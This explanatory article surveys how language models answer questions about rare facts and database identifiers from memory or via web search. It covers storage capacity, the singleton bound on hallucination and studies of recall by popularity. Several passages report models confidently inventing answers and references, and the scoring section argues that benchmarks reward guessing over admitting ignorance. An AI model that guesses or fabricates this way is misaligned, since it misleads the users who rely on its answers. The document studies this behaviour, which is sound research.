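# Memory versus web search: how language models answer questions about rare facts and identifiers

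## Answering from memory and answering with a search tool

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, mainly by predicting the next word. It can answer a factual question in two ways. In parametric recall, the model writes the answer without an outside source, using what training stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the network. It can also call a web-search tool and write the answer from the pages that come back. Either method works for the capital of France, but the results differ for facts that few documents mention, such as the birth date of a minor painter, and for identifiers, which are codes that each refer to exactly one record in a database.

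### How facts get into the weights

A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Training adjusts the weights to make the word that actually comes next in a text more probable, and a network that has stored Franklin Roosevelt's year of birth will better predict sentences about his birth.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They tested it on wordings it had not seen, to distinguish knowledge of the facts from memorised sentences. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Its performance then stalled for a time nearly proportional to the number of people, while it formed the circuits needed for recall. In these circuits, early attention layers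 combine the parts of a name into one internal representation, which serves as a key for retrieving information from the feed-forward layers, roughly as in a key-value table. Only after the stall did the model link individuals to their attributes, and it then also began to give overconfident answers about people who were not in its training data. The set-up is artificial, but it suggests that models begin to make confident errors at the same time as they begin to recall facts.

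Models also store facts to varying degrees. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models could confirm a correct answer before they could produce it. Further training on unrelated facts then harmed the models' ability to produce answers more than their ability to recognise them. With real data, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 also recognised answers before they could produce them. For winning lottery numbers, which are arbitrary strings that few people write about, the gap between recognising and producing did not fully close for any year from 2002 to 2024.

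In a closed-book test, a model must produce the answer without a search tool or documents. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) named the test after exams for which students must memorise the material. The share of trivia questions the paper's models answered correctly rose from 29% at 220 million weights to 50% at 11 billion.

Such a test is easiest to interpret when the training text is public. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the 97 million documents used to train a small open model for the answers to two standard question sets. On questions whose answers they could not find, the model scored 0.8% and 1.5%.

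In a search-enabled test, the model may call a search tool before it answers. Measuring the gain from search requires asking the same questions with and without the tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports closed-book (without search) and search-enabled scores for 15 models. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 31% closed-book and 73% with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% and 84%. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores does not measure its gain from search.

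### What happens in a search

*Web search tool*, a page in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, gives the example of a user who asks when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date", the search service returns a ranked list that includes Wikipedia's article on him, and the model answers "April 30, 1916" with a link to the article. Errors can occur at any of six steps: deciding whether to search, writing a query, receiving ranked pages, reading them, picking the statement that answers the question, and writing the answer.

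A model with a search tool first has to decide whether to use it. According to Claude Platform Docs, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly from "stable knowledge". An obscure fact that never changes fits neither description well. Models sometimes fail to search even for recent changes, where the need is plain. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic 288 questions about well-reported recent changes. The models searched on 88% to 94% of the questions and were wrong whenever they did not search.

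Most of the errors that remained with search in that study came from poor queries or inadequate sources. Two annotators sorted the wrong search-enabled answers by the step that failed. On questions about older, dated facts, a poor query explained 50% to 60% of the failures, depending on the model. Outdated or insufficient sources explained 23% to 40%, and misuse of good evidence explained only 11% to 17%.

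On harder questions, which give several scattered clues to one answer, *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) found that most errors came after the search had returned the right page. Of 79 wrong answers, the search had failed to return that page in only 3. In 53 cases the page was among the results but the agent neither opened nor cited it, and in the other 23 the agent opened or cited it and still answered wrongly. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Kale allowed at most two searches of the live web, whereas these agents could search repeatedly in a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents that was sure to hold the answer. When retrieval is easier, a larger share of the errors occurs in the later steps of choosing and using pages.

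Models that search the web often don't read the pages they find. A search engine shows a snippet, a few lines of text, with each result, and a model can answer from the snippet alone. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examines facts that changed after the models' training ended. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's lightest model of that series, opened no page in 54% of its searches. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over, and cited an old article on PayPal's own site. Across seven model configurations that received identical search results, answers from snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The models chose when to open a page, so harder questions could account for part of that gap. In a direct test, the open model gemma-4-31b endorsed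 an outdated claim about a sports player in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page in the results, and in none when the researchers gave it the page.

The model must then pick the right statement. A page about one person usually mentions other people and their dates and offices. *SearchAuditor* (2026) has a catalogue of root causes, with one label for a true fact attached to the wrong person, work or date, and another for answers without support in the evidence, which covers guesses and gaps that the model fills from memory.

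Memory can interfere even while the model is writing its answer. Walters and colleagues gave a small open model a player's current Wikipedia page and a fact sheet that named the old club, then measured which club the network ranked higher at each layer. When the model failed, the new club ranked higher at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. Citations offer limited protection, since 27 of the 33 citations attached to out-of-date answers pointed to a page that contradicted the answer.

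### Rare facts and recent facts

The long tail is the very large number of facts that each appear rarely in text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the field has no single agreed definition. In practice, researchers sort subjects by popularity, as a stand-in for how often facts about them appeared in the training data. They usually measure popularity by Wikipedia page views, or by citation count for scientific papers. *TailNLG* (2026) instead counts the statements about a subject in Wikidata, Wikipedia's structured sister database, and the Wikipedia pages on it. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines six such statistics, including page views, page length and the number of outside databases that list the subject.

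To check these stand-ins, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compares page views with the probability that 22 models assign to a thing's name. The rank correlation averages 0.70 and ranges from 0.51 to 0.85, which is good enough to sort thousands of questions into bands but poor for judging any single one. Where the training text is open, researchers can count mentions directly, as *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) does for 2,000 people, places and other things. These counts can also be wrong, because a word like "us" can mean the United States or be a pronoun.

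A deeper weakness is that nearly all of these measures describe the entity rather than the fact. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a question asking which famous drummer opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. The answer is Travis Barker, who is well known, but the restaurant is much less so.

Recent facts are a different problem from rare ones, because a model's memory lacks anything that happened after its training cutoff, however popular the topic. PayPal's new chief executive was in the business news, so a question about the appointment would rank as easy by page views. Asked without search about facts that had changed since its cutoff, GPT-5.6 Luna still got 24 of 103 right, probably because some changes are easy to infer. A model has little or no memory of a rare fact, but when a fact has recently changed, it often firmly remembers the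 old answer, which competes with the search results. Davidson and colleagues saw a version of this in training: models that had learned an updated fact gave the new answer when asked directly but kept confirming the old one too. A study that mixes rare and recent questions therefore mixes two reasons for searching, and the average gain it reports from search may not apply to either kind.

### How graders score answers

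Most current tests grade each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and its well-known flaw is that it rewards guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that has no idea when a person's birthday is. A random date will be correct about once in every 365 attempts, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know.

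Graders discourage guessing in several ways. Haas and colleagues use an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) subtracts a penalty *k* for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. If a model is right with probability *p*, answering scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than declining only when *p* is above *k*/(*k* + 1). That threshold is 80% with a penalty of 4, and with no penalty any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a hallucination rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance.

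The choice between memory and search matters a good deal. The first three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The other rows are calculated from those three.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |
| Correct (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| F1 score | 30 | 24 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all that were not correct | 33% | 99% |
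| Score with a penalty of 4, per 100 questions | −82 | −276 |

o4-mini is slightly better on accuracy but far worse on everything else. Some writers, including OpenAI, use "hallucination rate" for the plain share of wrong answers in the third row, so the phrase can refer to either 26% or 33%.

Newer models show the same split. As of November 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis test, 68%, but ranked third on the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

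How often a model declines to answer also affects any comparison between memory and search. The research group Epoch AI reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that before August 2026 it gave models only the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI then added an instruction to guess, and the average rate of declining among retested models fell from 15% to under 1%. A model that often declines has more to gain from search, because search also leads it to answer questions it would otherwise decline.

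Automatic graders make mistakes as well. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers that exact matching had marked wrong, only 62% were actually wrong. The rest were worded differently from the answer key, missing from it, or replies to questions with no definite answer.

### Identifiers

An identifier is a code that names exactly one record in a database, and identifier mapping is the task of finding the code for a given name, or for the same thing in another database. Answers are usually easy to check, since a code either matches or it does not. For example, the hardcover of Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* has the ISBN 978-0-374-27563-1, which cannot be worked out from the title. The paperback has a different ISBN, 978-0-374-53355-7, so an answer can identify the right book but the wrong edition. A nearly correct ISBN is still wrong, because one wrong digit makes it invalid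 and two or more can turn it into the ISBN of another book.

An ISBN is a mostly opaque identifier, meaning that its characters don't describe the thing it names, although its first digits indicate a language area and a publisher. A lexical identifier resembles the name. Geneticists write TP53 for the gene of tumour protein p53, and someone who knows the protein could nearly guess the symbol. The genome database Ensembl lists the same gene as ENSG00000141510, which nobody could guess. Many codes are partly guessable. The original SimpleQA had eight questions about the codes of India's regional transport offices, such as NL-08 for the district of Phek in Nagaland. A model that knows the state can work out the letters, but it must either remember the number or look it up.

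Searching the web has its own difficulties, because search engines rank pages by relevance to a query, while finding an identifier requires one exact record. Six kinds of evidence help show how well memory and search work. Theory can show which errors to expect from a model that learns by predicting text. Frequency studies can show whether accuracy follows popularity, but not that rarity causes the errors. Paired tests can show how much search adds on the same questions, and manipulated tests can show what happens when researchers change one factor, such as the pages a model receives. Interventions can show how many errors disappear with a different tool. Observation of products can show what users actually get, but usually not why.

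## What theory predicts about rare facts

Two lines of theory apply to rare facts. Measurements of storage capacity show whether a model has room for them. A statistical argument predicts how often a model should get facts wrong when they appear only once in the training text, regardless of its capacity.

### How much a model can store

Researchers count stored knowledge in bits. Picking one of *V* equally likely answers takes log₂ *V* bits, so a birthday takes about 8.5 bits and a code with 262,144 possible values takes 18. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) uses a counting argument to find the smallest number of weights that can hold a table of arbitrary facts. If each weight stores *b* bits, *W* weights have at most 2^(*bW*) different settings. There are *V*^*K* ways to assign one of *V* values to each of *K* names, and a model that can learn any of these tables needs a separate setting for each,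 so *bW* must be at least *K* log₂ *V*. The argument doesn't establish how many bits of fact training actually stores in each weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store per weight. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million weights on biographies of invented people, each containing about 47.6 bits besides the name. They then calculated the bits stored per weight from how well each model predicted the words that carry facts. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the figure fell to about 1. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

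Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on random strings of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), which have no pattern, so a model can predict a particular string only by memorising it. As the training set grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a level roughly proportional to the model's size. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

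The newest estimate, 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight, is closer to the lower number. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest model that could recall every fact in a random set without error, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact. The sets ranged from 1,560 to 49,920 facts. Their design gives every entity its own token, and in the largest case the table of token vectors contained 99% of the weights. Real models spell most names with several tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the result may not apply to them exactly.

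Two other measurements widen the range a little. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for one family of small models trained on random data. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per weight for an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of nearly five, probably because the researchers used different data and trained for different lengths of time. This difference matters very little for a table of identifiers.

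### Room for a table of identifiers

*MetaBench* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) took its identifier questions from a table of 130,005 entries on metabolites, the small molecules of living cells. Without search, no model scored above 0.87% on these questions. Telling 130,005 codes apart takes 17 bits per code. At a slightly generous 18 bits each, the table comes to about 2.3 million bits.

| Measurement | Bits per weight | Weights needed for the table |
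|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 0.65 million |
| Basareh and colleagues | about 2.1 | 1.1 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 1.2 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 2.3 million |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 3.0 million |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures, mostly junk text | about 0.05 | 47 million |

A model with 70 billion weights would need about 0.002% of them to store this table at 2 bits per weight. Storing names as well as codes, or both directions of each mapping, would take a few times as many. The smallest model that Lu and colleagues tested has 270 million weights, so lack of room for this table cannot explain the failures.

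A model's total storage is still limited, though, and rare facts have to share it with everything else in the training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 2,000 times less. Compression helps, but not nearly enough to close that gap, so a model keeps only some of the information.

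Larger models seem to store more rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have been catching up quickly on reasoning tests. Part of the fit comes from the test's design, because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. Larger models have usually also been trained on more text.

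How much a model remembers depends heavily on repetition. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk text, biographies of 100 million people who each appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. This junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by up to 20-fold when each useful fact appeared 100 times. When each appeared 1,000 times, capacity was only 1.3-fold lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. Junk that repeated the same few facts did no harm. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page could have the same effect.

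They give the serial number of a random product as an example of web content that a model may have no use for, and a database accession number looks much the same in training text. A pair of codes from a metabolite table may appear in a few database files and hardly anywhere else, far short of 100 times. Too little exposure is therefore a much better explanation for a model's failure to recall these pairs than too little storage space. The pairs could still be in the weights, because a model can store a rare fact and fail to recall it.

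### The singleton argument

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a model should be expected to state falsehoods even if its training text contained no errors. Their answer concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody could work out from other facts.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million true statements of people's birthdays, each drawn independently from everything people write on the subject. Of these, 20 million (20%) are singletons, meaning that the person's birthday appears nowhere else in the text. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text lacks that birthday. A newly written statement is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 20% of new statements will give birthdays that the training text never mentioned. This is the Good-Turing estimate, which goes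 back to Alan Turing.

A base model is a network that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained further to be a helpful assistant. Learning to predict tends to make a model calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and a language model is calibrated if it produces statements about as often as they occur in real text. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training text would put 100% of its probability on statements that make up 80% of the birthday statements people write. Training would correct this overconfidence, so about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements give birthdays that were not in its training text.

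The model can only guess the birthdays that the text left out, and each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of the 20% will be false. The error rate is therefore at least about the share of singletons. The errors fall on the missing birthdays, not on the singletons, which the model may have learned perfectly well. The share of singletons is only an estimate of how much the text left out.

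In 2025 Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues at OpenAI extended the argument to questions and answers, with "I don't know" as a possible reply. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of singletons, *W* is now the number of possible wrong answers, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For the birthdays above, 2/*W* is 0.5 percentage points and the term with *N* is 1.5 points, so a perfectly calibrated model errs on at least 18.0% of questions. With 1 million examples instead of 100 million, that minimum drops to 7.7%. The paper also proves that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the minimum, at most 20.1% with 100 million examples.

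### How well identifiers fit, and how far the bound reaches

Opaque identifiers fit the theory's central assumption better than birthdays do, because nothing about a compound's name reveals its code. Each code also has one standard written form, as the theory assumes, and far more possible wrong answers than a birthday has. Kalai and Vempala's original bound subtracts 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones, at 99% confidence. For birthdays that is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, which takes a 20% bound below zero. For a code with 262,144 possible values, it is about 0.1 points.

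Identifiers don't fit the theory perfectly. The KEGG database gave some of its lowest compound numbers to very common substances (water is C00001 and ATP is C00002), so its codes are not quite random. Lexical identifiers such as TP53 don't fit at all, because a model can often work them out.

The assumption of independent draws is a bigger problem. A database file that lists 130,005 pairs once each consists entirely of singletons. The Good-Turing estimate would then be that nearly every future pair is new, although the file may contain every pair anyone will ask about. The singleton share is therefore a poor guide for bulk tables, though it is a good one when facts turn up one by one in ordinary writing, such as obituaries. For a model trained on such a table once, the experiments on exposure are more informative than the bound.

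The argument also doesn't cover facts that are repeated in training text. Kalai and Vempala expected references to articles to appear there several times, because authors and indexes advertise them. They therefore saw no statistical need for models to invent references, but models do. In May 2025, without searching, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's dissertation. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause of invented references.

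Attempts to use the bound as a precise formula have had little success. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to fit coefficients for the singleton share and for miscalibration, but the values varied widely with the model's type, its capacity and the data, so they settled for a qualitative relationship. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives no useful bound once the corpus is large enough, because its error term grows with the number of documents. A stronger version avoids this problem by assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency. *Innovation* also gives new lower bounds.

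The bound also doesn't apply to every model that people use. OpenAI's paper describes a trivial system that never makes an error because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system escapes the bound because it is uncalibrated, and any model can in principle escape it by declining to answer when unsure. Later training already makes models less calibrated. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they prefer. So the theorem explains why a base model makes things up, but doesn't by itself explain why a finished assistant still does.

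Search makes a more fundamental difference because the singleton bound limits what a method can learn from a fixed set of training examples, and a page fetched after training is additional evidence. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to make errors about a document it has been given, since it could check its answer against the text. They also think their analysis justifies consulting a database of facts when answering, even one built only from the training text.

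OpenAI's paper describes its wider analysis as covering models that search. That analysis rests on a more general inequality, in which a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies answers as valid or invalid. The inequality still holds with search, but a model that has found the right record can tell the valid code from the others, so the minimum error rate it implies may be close to zero. The theory therefore predicts errors when models answer questions about rare facts from memory, but errors made with the right page open may have other explanations.

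### Scoring that rewards guessing

The OpenAI paper argues that finished assistants still make things up because the tests developers compete on reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined score answers only as right or wrong, so a model that guesses can score higher than one that admits ignorance. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting ignorance. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if the model knew it, and got three different wrong dates.

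Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that adding more tests of hallucination won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They propose stating a confidence target in the instructions of existing tests, for example telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% sure, because a mistake loses 9 points. They published a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May 2026.

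It is easy to prove that guessing raises a model's expected score under such grading, but the proof cannot show that these scores shape how developers train their models, which is harder to establish. OpenAI's own gpt-5-thinking-mini often declines to answer, so a developer can evidently accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors.

The direct incentive to guess opaque identifiers is also tiny. Guessing birthdays at random earns about 0.27 points per 100 questions, while guessing codes with 262,144 possible values earns about 0.0004. If scoring leads models to invent codes, it is probably because they learn to guess on questions where guesses are more likely to be right, and the habit carries over to codes.

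When a search doesn't produce a confident answer, accuracy scoring still rewards a model for guessing over admitting that it didn't find the record. OpenAI's summary of the paper adds that no amount of search or reasoning will bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find, but a model can always decline to answer.

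## Studies that relate accuracy to how common a fact is

Theory predicts that a model answering from memory will make more errors on facts that appear rarely in its training text. Researchers have tested this by grouping questions by how common the facts are and comparing accuracy across groups. Early studies found that accuracy fell steeply on rarer facts and attributed this mainly to missing knowledge. Newer studies suggest that the largest models store many rare facts but can't always recall them.

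### Counting training documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared accuracy with how often facts appear in the training text itself. They used software to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of public training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they then counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Their questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google. The counts are rough. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

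Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of the trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The number of documents that mention only the subject of the question, or only the answer, predicts accuracy less well. It correlates with accuracy across all questions, but not among questions whose subject and answer appear together in fewer than five documents.

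Accuracy could also rise with the document count if questions about rare facts were harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents. Models that received the paragraph containing the answer showed the same trend. So questions about rare facts are not harder to understand, but their answers could still be harder to guess. A model that knows nothing about an Italian poet has some chance of guessing his birthplace if it is Florence, but almost none if it is a small village.

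To test whether relevant documents cause higher accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web pages. They then chose 100 trivia questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, so the documents do cause the higher accuracy on common facts. Both models did badly on questions with few relevant documents, and the difference between them was small. Accuracy on those questions was already low, so deleting documents could reduce it only slightly, and the experiment can't show how much a handful of documents helps.

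Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to learn rare facts. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of their size (R² = 0.98). Extending that line to human accuracy gives more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) weights, although the paper's introduction mentions one quadrillion (10¹⁵). The largest open model in Li's test of obscure facts has 1.6 trillion.

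An extrapolation that long is unreliable, and the relationship may not be a straight line. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examines how accurately models recall scholarly references, and fits an S-shaped curve relating accuracy to a combination of model size and how often the topic appears in training data. At the bottom of the curve, models fabricate references from a template. Accuracy then climbs steadily and levels off. A straight line fitted near the bottom of such a curve could greatly overestimate the size a model needs. The curve explains about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to fit it, and the pattern also holds across a wider set of 38.

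### Popular, middling and rare entities

In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general subjects, and tested 16 models on them. They measured popularity by votes and views where available, and otherwise by the number of recorded facts or published works. Their prompt told each model to reply "unsure" when it wasn't confident.

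The researchers divided the entities into three tiers that each held a third of the total popularity. On the film database IMDb, the 767 most popular titles formed the head, the next 4,113 formed the torso, and the other 7.5 million formed the tail. For each of 423 question templates, the researchers drew the same number of questions from each tier, so the tail didn't contain harder kinds of question.

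GPT-4 was the most accurate of the 16 models. Its accuracy, in percent, fell from tier to tier overall but not in every subject.

| Subject | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| Films | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 |
| Books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 |
| Academic research | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| General | 47.6 | 36.5 | 27.3 |

GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers on the tail (15.9%) than on the head (23.3%) because it declined more often, but the share of attempted questions it got wrong rose from 37% to 46%. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, gave more wrong answers as the entities became rarer, from 30.3% on the head to 38.6% on the tail.

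One of GPT-4's errors shows how a popular fact can displace a rare one. Asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel of that title, instead of Stuart Woods.

Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 got only 46% right. The popularity of the relation, such as birthplace or sister college, had no consistent effect on accuracy. GPT-4 did better on the more common relations (42.9% against 36.8%), while ChatGPT did better on the rarer ones (22.3% against 18.6%).

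Current models recall far more than GPT-4 did in 2023. Sun and colleagues pointed out that a model may answer wrongly because it lacks the fact or because it fails to produce a fact it has. Neither their study nor Kandpal and colleagues' study could distinguish these two causes.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiProfile, a test built to separate them. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

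Two of the ten questions test whether the model has encoded the fact, meaning that it can reproduce the fact in a context like the one where it probably learned it. The first gives the model the opening of the Wikipedia article up to the words "along with bassist" and asks it to continue. The second gives much the same text and then asks for the bassist's name. The text before the answer averages 116 words and never includes it.

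Four questions test whether the model can recall the fact without that text. Two are direct questions that ask for the bassist, and two are reverse questions that ask for the band. In each pair, one question is close to Wikipedia's wording and the other uses everyday language. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these and test whether the model recognises the right answer.

Each model answered every question eight times, and the researchers calculated a grade for each question:

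grade = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model counts as encoding a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding questions. It counts as knowing the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. The researchers tested 13 models with and without thinking, the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer, but they always tested encoding without it so that a model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored.

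The table gives the percentage of facts in each state for five of the models. It leaves out the few facts that a model had not encoded but could answer with thinking.

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
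| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had encoded 95%, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34%. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the model with 27 billion. The share encoded but not recalled rose over the same range, so size improved storage much more than access.

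Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the fifth of pages with the fewest views and the fifth with the most. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Multiplying the two rates gives recall of about 60% for all rare facts and 84% for all popular ones, a gap of 24 points. If the model had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but recalled them no better, the rare figure would have risen only to 63%, so the difference in encoding explains about 3 of the 24 points.

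The definitions make the recall problem look larger than it would to someone asking an ordinary question. A model gets credit for encoding a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it must pass all four recall tests to count as knowing it. GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and failed on the other 17% or so. Under the stricter definition, which also requires the reverse questions, the failure rate is about 35%.

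The encoding tests may also help the model, because an article's opening paragraph can narrow the possible answers and a model might infer some that it had not stored. The researchers reduced this risk by having a model select facts that were hard to guess. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a smaller hint, only the first token of the answer. As a stricter control, it compares the result with that of supplying wrong first tokens that are just as probable and belong to the same type of answer.

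The cut-off of 0.5 matters less, since the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts at a stricter cut-off of 0.99. Automatic grading doesn't explain the result either, since graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 sampled answers.

### Reverse questions

A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question whose answer is A. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. WikiProfile shows it in nearly every model. GPT-5 passed the reverse questions for 74% of the facts it had encoded, about 9 points lower than for the direct questions. The larger models' most common kind of error was failing only the reverse questions.

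In multiple-choice form, by contrast, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

A correct answer to a reverse multiple-choice question shows that the model has the fact in some form, but not that it stored the link in both directions. The question lists possible bands, including Love and Money, so the model can check whether Bobby Paterson was the bassist of each one. This check uses the direction the model learned, so a model that had stored the link in only one direction could still answer correctly.

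Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing and questions in everyday language, and found no significant difference. They argue that a model recalls a fact less well when the question departs from the conditions in which the model learned it. Their results support this for the direction of the question but not for its phrasing.

### What thinking recovers

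In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and fewer than 20% of those it had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare encoded facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3, which narrowed the gap between them from 21.4 points to 12.5. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

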